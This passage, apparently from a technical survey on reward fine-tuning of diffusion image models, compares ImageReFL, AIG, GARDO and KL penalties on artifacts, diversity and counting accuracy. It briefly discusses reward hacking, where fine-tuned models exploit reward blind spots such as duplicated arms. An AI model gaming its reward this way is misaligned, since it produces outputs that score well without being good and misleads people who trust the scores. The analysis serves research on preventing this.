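ImageReFL lowered the trained reward but raised both held-out scores and brought the images closer to photographs. Twenty participants judged its images more varied than ReFL's in 69 to 77 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and reward. They also found its images more attractive in three of the four settings. The exception was Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2.1, where ImageReFL won 46 percent of comparisons.

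### If artifacts arise late

Both sampling methods use the tuned model for the last steps, when there is little chance left to correct errors. In the earlier example, the tuned model's estimates lie 0.5 above the axis that holds the data. If the sampler's last step moves all the way to the tuned model's estimate, the result is 0.5 off the axis even if the original model ran every earlier step. Reversing the order would remove the offset, because an ideal original model would return a point on the axis.

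Huang and colleagues reduced artifacts by stopping guidance early, leaving the later steps unguided. AIG and ImageReFL protect the early steps, where images start to lose variety. Neither approach protects against both artifacts and loss of variety, and the right choice depends on whether the reward mainly damages composition or texture.

The improvement in FID suggests that ImageReFL's late steps did little overall harm, but greater variety alone can improve FID. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the reward may still introduce artifacts, though they consider their method more robust than ReFL. Training the late steps on noised photographs may help, since the network at least starts from natural images with noise added.

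### When the original model is the problem

All of these methods except training on real images use the original model as the standard, but the original makes mistakes. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, often misspells words, so a version that spells every word correctly has to differ from the original.

He and colleagues tested this with counting. They trained the model on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked for ten or eleven.

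| Training | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 1% |
| Penalty with β = 0.04 | 9% | 7% |
| Penalty with β = 0.01 | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 38% | 18% |

The strong penalty prevented most of the improvement. An image of ten objects can be natural, but the original model draws them badly. *iADD* (2026) also found that a KL penalty made fine-tuning more robust to reward hacking, but the results did not match those of the paper's own method without a KL penalty.

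A KL penalty can't distinguish a repair from an exploit that was equally rare in the original model's images. If the original model draws ten objects correctly in 1 percent of images for a prompt, raising that share to 38 percent requires a KL divergence of at least 1.09 nats. So does raising the share of images with a duplicated arm from 1 to 38 percent. Only the reward can separate the two cases, and many rewards are barely sensitive to the extra arm.

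The case for leaving the pretrained manifold is strongest when the original model is weak, as the smaller Janus-Pro seems to have been, and the reward checks a real property of the image. However, in the *GARDO* experiments, the unpenalized GenEval run gained accuracy while its HPSv3 score fell from 9.70 to 6.73, so an image with the correct number of objects can still be poor.

This also complicates measuring drift. Passaro and colleagues compute FID against the original model's images, so a tuned model can score worse for drawing the right number of zebras. They acknowledge that their method preserves the original model's biases along with its diversity. Real photographs are a better standard for hands, lettering and counts, but a poor one for prompts that no photograph could match.
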